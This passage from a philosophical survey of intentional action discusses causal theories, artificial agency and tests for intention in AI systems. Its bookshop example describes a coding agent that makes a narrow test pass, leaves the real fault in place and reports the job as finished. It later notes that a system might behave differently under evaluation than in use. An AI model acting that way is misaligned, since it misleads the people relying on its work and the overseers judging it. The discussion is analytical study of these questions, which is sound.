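Some philosophers think the repairs fail because the causal theory itself is wrong. If practical knowledge is part of what makes something an action, as Anscombe held, the problem arises only because causal theorists split an action into a mental state and a movement, and then have to reconnect them. Yair Levy and Lucy O'Brien conclude that we should treat action as basic and use it to explain other things. O'Brien also argues that the causal theory is circular, because if we explain raising an arm by an intention to raise it, we have used the idea of raising an arm to explain itself.

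Shepherd replies that an agent can intend to get some object, or to produce some pattern of movement, without having a concept of action. He adds that causal theorists don't have to break action down into simpler parts, only to claim that causation is a necessary part of it. Without that claim, he argues, we would have to allow intentional actions that nothing about the agent causes. Davidson combined a causal theory with doubts about any full analysis. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil defends his view that trying to specify the right sort of causal history is hopeless and even harmful.

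Anscombe's followers may have a similar problem, as Sarah Paul has argued about rivals to the causal theory. Some of them say that if a person who is writing a letter finishes it, this will be no accident, because her representation of what she is doing guides her. They must then explain "no accident", just as causal theorists must explain "in the right way".

Teleologists object that deviance is not a causal notion. Nature contains causes and effects, but a route between them is right or wrong only in relation to what someone was aiming at. They therefore argue that the causal theorist uses the idea of a goal to explain goals. Sehon makes this complaint about Jesús Aguilar's theory, which also appeals to reliability. Sehon thinks the theory tacitly relies on how the agent would respond to reasons if she had different mental states. Shepherd answers that in his own account he keeps the plan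 fixed and considers only how often it would lead to a match. This avoids Sehon's complaint, but a plan still represents a goal, and Shepherd leaves it to other theories to explain how anything comes to represent one.

The teleologists' method also has trouble with some of these cases. Sehon recommends that we identify an agent's goal by looking for the most valuable outcome to which her behaviour would be a good means. Loosening his hold was an excellent way for the climber to get rid of the weight, so this method seems to imply that he did it for that purpose. Sehon allows exceptions, such as someone who wires a new car battery in a way that burns out the cables. His wiring was an ideal way to ruin them, but it fits better with everything else we know about him to say that he made a mistake. This is less help with the climber, because he did want to be free of the weight.

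Teleologists can also ask what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Mele objects that someone might be manipulating a person's behaviour so that it passes all such tests, while the person only thinks he is acting. He also says that something must make the answers to these tests true. Löhrer suspects that this merely repeats the causal theorist's demand for a cause, and describes the dispute as a stalemate.

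The climber's hands would have opened even if he had just learned that a safety latch was holding the other man's weight. A teleologist can take this to show that he was not directing his hands towards any goal. A causal theorist can agree, and can also explain why his hands would have opened anyway, since his nervousness caused them to open.

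## Whether artificial agents can act intentionally

Many philosophers doubt that robots and software systems can act, though nobody doubts that the climber can, even though his hands opened without his letting go. Calling a system an "artificial agent" does not settle the question. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that "agentic" in software engineering is a technical term for systems that pursue goals with some autonomy and use tools, whereas philosophers who discuss agency are interested in intentions and in how an agent's mental states cause what it does.

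### Can it act, and which of its behaviour is action?

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates the question of whether a system can act from the question of which parts of its behaviour are actions. Philosophers have concentrated on the second question because they started from healthy human adults, whose ability to act is not in doubt. With artificial systems, Wong argues, we have to ask whether they can act before we can pick out their actions. Even a system that never acts could produce some outputs because it has learned to and others because of a faulty circuit, so this difference does not establish that the learned outputs are actions. But we also need some idea of what a system's actions would be before we can say that it is able to act, so the two questions are not entirely independent.

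Wong describes two ways of finding out whether a system can act. One, the architectural approach, resembles a physiologist's work. Researchers start with clear examples of agents, work out what inside them makes action possible, and look for the same thing in other systems. Some think it is the faculty of reason, others think it is central control of the body's movements, and still others think that only living or lifelike systems can act.

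The behavioural approach is more like the work of a field biologist who meets an unknown species and can only watch and interact with it. Alan Turing's test for thinking takes this approach by having a judge try to tell a computer from a person in a typed conversation. In one experiment that Wong cites, people judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real people 67%.

If we look only for the architecture of familiar agents, we may wrongly exclude agents that work differently. Judging by behaviour alone will probably make us count too many things as agents, since people readily see agency even in moving geometric shapes, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. Wong recommends combining the two approaches, because we would stop calling a system an agent if we discovered that nothing inside it could support the description. The account of intentional action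 as an intended change combines them, since it requires a representation inside the agent and implies that the agent will correct its behaviour when things go wrong.

### Four conditions

One can state the argument for intentional action in artificial agents as follows:

1. An agent acts intentionally if it produces a doing, represents the doing and its result in a way that guides the doing, has a purpose of its own, and monitors what happens against both its intention and its purpose.
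2. Some artificial agents do all of this.
3. Therefore, some artificial agents act intentionally.

Critics can reject the first premise by adding a further condition, such as consciousness. They can also accept it and deny that any artificial agent satisfies it. Here is how three systems compare:

| Condition | Thermostat | Robot arm | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | Switches the heating on or off | Sends commands to its motors | Writes commands that edit files and run tests |
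| Guiding representation | A temperature setting, at most | The planned movement and the part in its gripper | The task, the planned edit and the test result it needs |
| Purpose of its own | None | None | Disputed |
| Monitoring | Compares the temperature with the setting | Compares its position and grip with the plan | Reads the test results and revises the edit |

A thermostat switches the heating on and monitors the temperature, but it does not represent what it is doing. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps signalling to it indefinitely. Its setting is about a temperature because people marked degrees on the dial, and people also supply the purpose, which is to keep the room comfortable.

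Suppose the robot arm lifts metal parts from a tray onto a conveyor belt. It stores a target, uses a camera to find the part, and tries again if the part slips. In *Directive Representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Zina Ward (2026) asks what makes a state that directs behaviour a representation rather than merely a cause. A light switch, for example, affects what a lamp does without representing anything. Ward argues that existing answers to this kind of question do not work for directive states. One reason to say that the arm represents its target is that, unlike the switch, it produces different motor commands from the same stored target depending on where the part lies, and tries to correct its misses.

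The coding agent consists of a language model, which generates text, connected to tools for reading files, changing them and running programs. There is some evidence that such models represent things. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual "neurons" in language models that reliably encode places and times. This does not show that a representation of the finished repair guides a coding agent's edits. But the agent changes its edits in response to error messages and stops when the tests pass, as we would expect if such a representation guided it.

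*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists tracking one's success as one of the functional roles of intentions, and adds that agents need not intend every side effect they expect. A coding agent, too, can expect a side effect without intending it. It may expect a repair to slow the program down a little, but if a later change made the program fast again, the agent would not try to slow it down.

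Requiring a purpose is too strict, because people dance and hum intentionally without wanting anything further. If we drop the requirement, the case that the robot arm acts intentionally is stronger than the table suggests. The arm could then succeed weakly by getting the part onto the belt, though the notion of strong success would not apply to it. That notion does apply to the coding agent, because its users nearly always want something beyond the edit.

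### A repair that passes its tests

Suppose an online bookshop offers 10% off with a discount code, but its software doesn't apply the code. A customer who bought two €10 books complains that she paid €20 instead of €18. The shop's owner asks a coding agent to fix the fault. The only relevant test checks that an order of one €10 book comes to €9. The agent edits the function that calculates totals so that it takes 10% off only the first book in each order. The test passes and the agent reports that it has finished, but the next customer who buys two €10 books with the code pays €19.

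Whether the agent succeeded depends on the task it was assigned. If the owner had asked it only to make the test pass, it would have succeeded, because it edited the file and the test now passes. But she asked it to repair the fault, which is still there. An observer can tell this from the request, the code and the customer's bill, without deciding whether the system wants anything.

We can judge weak success this way as long as the agent's intention matches its task, but here it may not. Perhaps only a representation of a passing test guided the agent, in which case it did what it intended but not what the owner asked. Or perhaps a representation of correct bills guided it, and it wrongly took the passing test as a sign that the bills were correct. If it had tried an order of two books before stopping, that would have been some evidence that it was aiming at correct bills.

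Strong success is harder to judge, because several parties may have purposes:

| Whose purpose | Wanted consequence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's | Customers pay the right price | Failed |
| The developer's | The owner finds the agent useful and keeps paying for it | Fulfilled until she notices the fault |
| The system's, if it took over the owner's | Customers pay the right price | Failed |
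| The system's, if it wanted nothing beyond a passing test | None | No question of strong success |

We cannot tell from how the developer trained the system which of the last two rows is correct. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for certain outputs and becomes more likely to produce similar ones. This developer may have rewarded the system for passing tests. But Francis Rhys Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that a system trained this way need not take the reward as its goal.

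One could stipulate that the owner's purpose counts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests that the common law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, is a useful framework for AI agents. On this model, the repair was not a strong success, because the owner did not get what she wanted. That is a sensible way to evaluate a product. But a human programmer working for the owner would also have his own purposes, such as earning his fee, and the legal model does not establish whether the coding agent has any.

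Chai and Railton (2026) write in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, which choose only the sub-goals and plans. Humans and other animals can also change their final goals. O'Brien (2019) holds in *Intentional agency* that an intentional agent must have some independence from the desires that its designer or biology gave it. Otherwise, it seems to be merely a "site" of causal processes and not a source of them.

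This does not exclude every agent that gets its goals from others. Employees act intentionally when they carry out instructions, and nobody chooses to be born with a liking for sugar. O'Brien's condition requires that an agent be able to hold such a desire back. Coding agents readily abandon a sub-goal that is not working. It is less clear that they can set aside a final goal in the relevant sense, because a system that refuses a request may be doing just what its developer trained it to do. Someone who thinks they can may reply that people's scruples also come from their upbringing, so the origin of a refusal does not settle the question either.

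### Searle and derived representation

John Searle argued in 1980 that computers have only derived representations, which are about something only because people use or interpret them that way. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but uses a rule book to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. People outside might think he understood Chinese, but he would not understand any of it. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols according to rules, which is all a computer does when it runs a program, is not enough for understanding.

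Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the distinction to language models and illustrates it with a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is only malfunctioning, because the reading means nothing to it. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, also holds that agency in Davidson's sense requires representations that arise within the system itself. If Keshet and Longin are right, a coding agent has no intentions in the full sense, so it cannot succeed even weakly.

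A common objection to Searle's example is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man, who is only part of it, does not. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rule book and work outdoors. The man would then be the whole system and still would not understand Chinese.

Another objection draws on Ruth Millikan's theory that representation depends on function. Grindrod argues that language models produce words by using a mapping between their internal states and the world, so their words are about the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if this is correct, it does not show that the models use the mapping *intentionally* or have mental states.

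That reply is fair, but Grindrod does not need to show that much. The sceptic denies that the system has any representations of its own that could guide it. If it has them, the remaining question is whether they guide it, which we can investigate.

The coding agent is also a better candidate than a chatbot that discusses dogs. A common worry about language models is that they learn words only from other words, without contact with what the words are about. Keshet thinks that adding images and sound has so far helped only a little. But when the coding agent writes a file's name in a command, that file changes without anyone having to interpret the name, and the agent can reread the file to check whether the change is there.

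Searle's followers can say that this is just a longer chain of causes, and that the file still means nothing *to* the agent. The dispute is then about whether a representation must mean something to whoever has it. Adams and Dickinson's experiments did not show what food meant to their rats either. Anyone who still accepts those experiments as evidence of purpose needs a further reason to reject similar evidence from machines. Searle's reason was that biological brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he did not identify those powers.

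### Dennett, List and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should ask instead how best to predict a system. We can predict a thermostat from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from what its makers designed it to do (the design stance). When a mouse sees a cat, it is much easier to take the intentional stance and say that the mouse is afraid and wants to escape. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system.

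This seems to make agency depend on who is looking. Keshet objects that having a useful way to predict a system doesn't show whether its beliefs mean anything to it. List tries to avoid the problem by treating the success of the intentional stance as *evidence* of agency, not as what agency consists in. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think that gravity consists in being a good explanation.

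List attributes choice to a system only if doing so clearly gives a better explanation. A thermostat does not meet this standard, because a mechanical explanation is simpler than saying that it "believes" the room is too cold, and just as good. The same is true of a basic chess computer, which we can describe as a device that maps each position on the board to a next position. Some AI systems may meet the standard, because a record of their calculations would not explain why they did one thing rather than another.

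List also asks whether a system's goals and representations make a difference to what it does. A state makes a difference if the system would not have acted as it did without that state, and would have acted the same way in other, similar circumstances if it had been in that state. The coding agent meets both conditions if it would have left the discount function alone without the task of repairing it, and would still have looked for the fault if the function had been in another file.

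An obvious objection is that the practicality of an explanation depends on us. List allows that a system may count as an agent because it is too complex for any other kind of explanation to be feasible. But then a cleverer engineer might discover that it had never been an agent. List would probably reply that different levels of description can all be correct. We can describe a person as a collection of cells, but to explain why she voted as she did, we need to mention her preferences. Dennett likewise thought that a Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would still miss real patterns if it never thought of people as having beliefs and desires.

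This is a good reply if the pattern really is in the system. Describing the agent as "trying to repair the discount" lets us predict that it will look for the fault in a new place if the first edit fails, whatever the exact wording of its commands. If that prediction is reliable, an engineer who can calculate every number in the model has a second explanation that doesn't refute the first.

Another objection is that many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. The comparison is imperfect, since a bear wakes up by itself. But people also do many things only when asked, and they do them intentionally.

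### Unity of purpose

The intentional stance works only if a system behaves fairly coherently, because we cannot predict much from goals that keep changing. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that philosophers tend to overlook this requirement when they explain agency by real representations inside a system. A system might contain many representations of goals, each of which guides some behaviour well, and still keep undoing its own work.

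In Shea's example, a person at a buffet wants food but also wants her friends' respect, so she does not gorge herself. She has to weigh these goals against each other fairly consistently. If she sacrificed her friends' respect for a sandwich and then gave up the sandwich for the sake of their respect, she would end up with neither. A coding agent would have the same problem if it removed a safety check to make the shop's software faster, restored the check to make it safer, and then removed it again.

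Francis Rhys Ward notes that language models can change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt, and is more willing to ascribe agency to systems that pursue coherent goals across many environments. If the agent did a careful or careless repair depending on how the owner laid out her request, it would be harder to say what the agent was aiming at.

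People can be incoherent too and still act intentionally. Someone may diet all week and then intentionally eat a whole cake on Sunday, and Bratman's video-game player aims at two targets while knowing that she cannot hit both. Shea accepts that a good deal of incoherence is normal in humans, and asks only for some unity, which comes in degrees. The more complicated a system's ways of pursuing goals become, the more it needs ways of keeping them from interfering with one another.

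Unity of purpose therefore matters mainly for Wong's question of whether a system is an agent. It does not determine whether a particular edit is intentional, since an agent can guide a single edit well even if it reverses that edit an hour later.

### Degrees of agency

Many recent accounts treat agency as a matter of degree. Longin argues that the narrow notion of agency, which requires human-like mental states, excludes every existing artificial system, while a broad notion includes them all. On one broad notion, an agent must be distinct from its surroundings and actively influence them according to some goal or norm. Longin thinks even simple rule-following programs meet these conditions, so neither notion distinguishes a robotic vacuum cleaner from a sophisticated robot.

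Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world without help, planning, and acting for reasons. One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on all five and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems have no overall ranking. For example, a game-playing program that runs without prompts may be more autonomous than a coding agent but worse at long-term planning.

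Chai and Railton use seven capacities instead, including representation, self-monitoring and learning from the difference between what a system expected and what it observed. They are willing to call a sponge larva an agent with a low profile because it swims towards light and looks for a place to settle, and they say the same of a vacuum cleaner that maps a room. Both differ from a speck of dust in a draught, even if the dust follows the same path. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades "functional agency" partly by how a system models outcomes. At the lowest level, the system has only learned which things occur together; at the next, it can predict what its own intervention would change; and at the highest, it can consider what would have happened had it acted differently.

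O'Brien objects to very broad categories of agent. If a category includes both insects and adult humans, few interesting things will be true of all its members. Dung could reply that this is why we need detailed profiles instead of a yes-or-no answer. A profile can show how a coding agent differs from a thermostat, even if neither acts intentionally.

However, treating agency as a matter of degree still leaves us to decide what counts as acting for reasons, which is one of Dung's dimensions. Dung suggests that it is enough for a system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them, and leaves open whether anything less would be enough. The four conditions considered here are less demanding. They concern whether a representation guides what the agent does, which can also be true to a greater or lesser extent.

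### Is sampling choosing?

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a procedure called sampling then picks one. The bookshop's agent might have had a 60% chance of starting an edit that discounts every book and a 30% chance of starting the one that discounts only the first. If the sampling had gone differently, the agent would have repaired the fault.

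Keshet argues that a draw of this kind is not a choice. It makes the output less predictable, but it does not make the system its author, because the system has not weighed the alternatives or committed itself to one. Keshet says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning before answering, since they pick a solution by its probability, its consistency or an external score, and do not recognize anything *as* a reason. O'Brien gives the similar example of a computer with an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it. The designer no longer determines what the computer does, but it is not clear that the computer controls its behaviour either.

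Keshet and O'Brien are right that chance does not turn behaviour into action, but a system that uses chance may still be able to act intentionally. A person who cannot decide between two identical windows may toss a coin and then open the left one intentionally. Developers can also switch off the randomness by having the system always take the most probable token. If sampling were the obstacle to intentional action, this would remove it, but Keshet surely would not accept that it does.

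Keshet can reply that the more basic obstacle is the lack of intrinsic representations, without which the system cannot treat an output as its own. That may be true, but the argument then depends on Searle's, and the point about sampling adds little.

The argument is also about single tokens, and we would not expect to find choice at that level, just as we do not look for a person's decision to open a window in the firing of one nerve cell. Suppose the coding agent runs ten times on the same task, writes ten different edits, and each time keeps revising until every order comes to the right total. Chance explains why the edits differ, but not why they all end in the same result, which a representation of that result would explain.

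Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next token in human text, without any correction of the model's own outputs. This leaves out the reinforcement learning that often follows, in which the model generates outputs and is adjusted according to how well they do. Such training does not give a system commitments, but it means we cannot dismiss the system's behaviour as mere imitation of human text.

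### A body, consciousness and reasons

On this account, a doing can be a command as well as a bodily movement, so an artificial agent needs no body. Chai and Railton distinguish embodied agents, such as robots, from digital agents, which perceive and act entirely within software and are so far more commercially mature. Wong sees no reason in principle why an artificial system that has never moved could not reason actively. The agent does need something it can affect and check. Dung mentions people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. They are certainly agents, though they have little power to change the world directly.

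A body may still help an agent separate what it causes from what merely happens. Francis Rhys Ward cites the idea that animals developed a sense of self partly because they had to tell which changes in their perceptions came from their own movements. A coding agent has a similar problem if a human programmer is editing the same files, since the programmer's work may be what made a test pass.

List and Dung both define agency without mentioning consciousness. List points out that many philosophers find it coherent to imagine a "zombie" that behaves just as a person does but experiences nothing. Such a being could have goals, choose between options and control what it does. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have subjective experiences, but add that we understand very little about consciousness. Fourneret and Jeannerod's line-drawing experiment does not settle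 whether acting intentionally requires consciousness, since it shows only that some monitoring can be unconscious. Someone who thinks, like Keshet, that an intention must mean something to its owner may well conclude that it does.

Anscombe's "Why?" question suggests that an intentional agent should be able to give reasons. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that AI systems cannot really do this. In their example, a man sketching a robot has an AI tool draw its arm. If someone asks why he shaded the arm that way, he can only say that the AI rendered it that way. They think people learn to give reasons among other conscious beings who can understand and challenge them, and that an AI system's explanations only simulate this practice.

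But many creatures seem to act intentionally without giving reasons. O'Brien compares a child with a cat. The child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and stops because she thinks it would be wrong to take it. The cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, and retreats. It adjusts what it is doing to what it perceives and wants, without judging that the dog is a reason to retreat. O'Brien thinks there is a useful general category that includes both animals and children. Butterfill's conclusion that there is more than one kind of purposive action also supports the view that only some intentional actions involve giving reasons.

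Unlike the cat, a coding agent readily gives reasons. If the owner asks why it changed a line, it may answer that it wanted to apply the discount. This is the kind of answer Anscombe was looking for only if it expresses what guided the edit. If the system merely generates a plausible explanation afterwards, the fluency of that explanation is not evidence of an intention.

### Responsibility and moral status

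Keshet's main conclusion is about moral responsibility, which requires more than acting intentionally. List illustrates this difference with the great apes. They plausibly have goals, choose between options and control what they do, but they largely lack the ability to think in moral terms, so we do not blame them as we blame people. An artificial agent could likewise act intentionally without being morally responsible. Keshet holds that designers, users and institutions remain responsible for current systems.

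Legal responsibility is a further question. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. One is individual, legal, non-human agency, so a legal system could in principle treat an AI system as a legal agent without treating it as a moral agent. The law already gives companies legal standing of their own.

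Moral status, which a being has if we should care about it for its own sake, is different from both. A newborn baby has moral status but is not responsible for anything. Dung tentatively suggests that agency might contribute to the moral status of artificial systems, but many philosophers think moral status depends on whether a being can suffer. So even if the coding agent edited the bookshop's software intentionally, the owner would still owe her customer a euro, and it would not follow that the agent is to blame for the wrong bill or that she would wrong it by switching it off.

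## Tests for intention in artificial agents

To determine what an artificial agent intended, courts and engineers need a definition of intention that they can apply to a machine. They may need it long before philosophers agree on whether such an agent can intend anything. Many current tests grew out of computer scientists' attempts to define intention in terms of causes and preferences.

### Outcomes that give a reason to act

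*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by how likely it thinks various outcomes are and how good each would be for it, expressed as a number called a utility. The paper defines an agent as intending an action if it could have done something else but expected no alternative to be better. The agent acts in order to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act if that outcome had already been settled.

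In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, so he intends to kill Rufus. He would have planted it whatever happened to Sibella, so he does not intend to kill her. But suppose he wants both of them dead. If either were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if it could not affect any of them. In this case, the set contains both deaths.

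Which outcomes an agent intends depends on which alternatives we consider. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative was no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it was another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

The answer also depends on how we divide up events. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If we treat the collision and the man's death as separate events, she intends only the collision, but if we treat them as one event, she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions are "model dependent" in this way. Anscombe's example of the pumper raises the same difficulty about how much of what an agent knows belongs to his intention. A formal model helps only if we divide up events in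 it as the agent does.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss the nephew who runs over his uncle by accident. He did not intend to hit the pedestrian, because he thought the man was a stranger and would have preferred not to hit him. But suppose he had recognised his uncle just as his agitation made him lose control of the car. Hitting him would then have been what the nephew most wanted, and the definition would count it as intended unless we added that he no longer had any alternative. They say that Davidson's climber had no alternative either, which gives the right answer only because whoever builds the model has already decided that the climber was not in control.

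Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from the law instead. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, because intent does not depend on success. For Ashton, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe the result, foresaw that its action might cause it, and aimed at it. We may infer the aim if the agent had an alternative that was less likely to cause the result.

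Taken literally, this last rule counts too much as directly intended. A person who opens a window despite the street noise could have left it shut, so by this rule she directly intends the noise. Ashton uses a separate category, "oblique intent", for side effects that are almost certain to accompany what an agent aims at, such as the passengers' deaths when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money. The law often treats causing such side effects as severely as aiming at them, which is a good reason for courts to test for them but not for counting them as purposes.

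### The robot surgeon

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, draw on both approaches. In the simplest form of their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

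They apply the definition to a case of Ashton's. A robot surgeon operates on a patient with a brain tumour, who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. The surgery kills the patient, but we would not say that the robot intended the death.

To see why, suppose the patient's survival is worth 100 to the robot and death is worth 0. The operation saves the patient in 20% of cases and leaves a scar worth −5. Operating then has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, and doing nothing has a value of 0, so the robot operates. We can now guarantee each outcome in turn, even if the robot does nothing, and check whether doing nothing becomes as good as operating.

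| Outcome guaranteed without surgery | Value of doing nothing | At least 15? | Does the robot intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, in the 20% of cases where surgery would work | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Death | 0 | No | No |
| The scar | −5 | No | No |

The first row covers only 20% of cases because the full definition fixes an outcome only in the cases where the agent intends to cause it. Removing the tumour also counts as intended, because if the tumour disappeared without surgery in those cases, the patient would survive and doing nothing would again be worth 20. The scar is a side effect, since having it without the operation would benefit nobody. Ashton's rule about alternatives gives the same answer about the death, which was even more likely without surgery, but it wrongly classifies the scar as an aim.

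Ward and colleagues' definition also avoids an odd implication of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Suppose an algorithm recommends videos and gains whenever the user keeps the app running. It gains most if the user falls asleep with the app on, but it cannot make this happen. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, this is the only case in which the algorithm intends the user to "watch". On Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends only what it believes it can affect.

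The definition covers means as well as ends, so it does not separate intention from purpose. The person at the window would stay in her chair if the window were certain to open without her, or if the room were certain to cool. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, not intentional action itself, so their definition is mainly about purpose. It may not apply to dancing for its own sake, because there is no further outcome that could be guaranteed without the dance.

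### Giving the agent what it wants

To use this definition directly, we would have to know what a system believes and wants. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system still does the same thing. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always responds to changes in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. The method resembles outcome devaluation, except that the experimenter guarantees the outcome instead of making it worthless.

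They first reinterpret some earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had learned the game on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent had practised with coins in many places and no longer headed for the end when a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

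Ward and colleagues then tried the method on the language model GPT-4. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that its first answer was meant to get him medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple.

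The test went wrong in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

The ambulance case has a similar weakness, because mentioning an ambulance suggests that someone has taken the symptoms seriously. With language models, it is hard to guarantee an outcome without also giving the model new information. An experimenter can sometimes avoid this by changing the surroundings instead of the request. For example, the bookshop owner could make the test pass before her coding agent starts work, and see whether the agent still corrects the bills.

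Later researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues compared what language models did with what they could do. Everitt's group found that pursuing a goal differs measurably from performing well, and that a model's tendency to pursue goals carries over between tasks. Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that when an agent's picture of the world is wrong, an observer can learn only a limited amount about its goals from its behaviour.

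### Five measures that leave out goals

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, avoid the problem of hidden beliefs by not mentioning beliefs or goals. They propose five measures that one could calculate from a record of an agent's actions and surrounding events.

| Feature | What it measures | Expected in intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | How uncertain the next action is, given the surrounding events | Fairly high |
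| Control | How far the agent acted despite events that made its action less likely | Present |
| Memory | How well past actions predict the next one | High |
| Endogeny | How little any single event adds to a prediction of the next action | High |
| Complexity | How much better events predict the action together than separately | High |

Control is the easiest to calculate. Suppose someone on her way to work keeps walking 80% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when there is a $20 bill on the ground. If she walks past a bill, the measure is log₂(0.4/0.8) = −1, which means she resisted one bit of distraction.

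Complexity takes a little longer. Imagine a controller that opens a window whenever outside air would make the room more comfortable:

| Room | Outside air | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | Cold | Open |
| Cold | Hot | Open |
| Hot | Hot | Shut |
| Cold | Cold | Shut |

If the four combinations are equally common, the window is open half the time, so we start with one bit of uncertainty. Learning only that the room is hot does not help, since the window is still as likely to be open as shut. The same is true of the outside temperature, so the two temperatures provide 0 bits separately. Together they determine whether the window is open, so they provide 1 bit. The complexity score is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

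An engineer could build this controller with a single "exclusive or" gate, the circuit that Pandžić and colleagues use to explain the idea. It also has perfect endogeny, because neither temperature alone predicts its action. Pandžić and colleagues would reply that no single feature is enough, and the controller does fail on conflict, since the two temperatures together completely determine its action. But a person who always opened the window in exactly these conditions would fail on conflict too, and her reliability would hardly make her actions less intentional.

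Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested the measures on any agent. They expect an agent that acts at random to score high on conflict and low on almost everything else, and an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings to score well on memory, endogeny and complexity. Even if they are right, the measures would show only that behaviour is organised in the way intentional action usually is. They do not identify the result or the consequence that the agent is after, so we could not use them to decide whether it had succeeded, even weakly. Agents that persist score higher on control and memory, and monitoring often produces persistence, but high scores do not show that the agent compares anything with what it intended.

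### Scoring a profile

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test for regulators. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The average score would place the system at one of five levels, from level 0 for an average below 1 to level 4 for an average of 3.6 or more. Higher levels would call for closer human oversight.

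Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts contracts, revises them without being told to and keeps track of its aims across drafts. They estimate its score at about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and suggest that a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses. However, a system with 3 points for every feature would have the same average as one with 4, 4, 0, 4 and 3, although the second might never act on its own initiative. They recommend looking at the separate scores as well, so that developers can, for example, limit a system's memory to reduce its commitment to long-term plans.

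"Purpose" is broader here than in the distinction between purpose and intention. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which reviews many such criteria, evaluators look for any stable goal that structures what the system does, which could be a result, such as a finished contract, or a consequence, such as a profitable deal. Foresight includes side effects, so a system would gain points for predicting harm it was not aiming at. Volition is not necessary for intentional action, since employees act intentionally when they carry out instructions. The commitment score comes closest to monitoring, because evaluators would interrupt the system and see whether it returned to its plan.

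The profile may still help people decide how closely to supervise a system, as Chiappetta and Mahari intend. They have not validated it, and they warn that a system might show one profile during an evaluation and another in use.

### What behaviour leaves open

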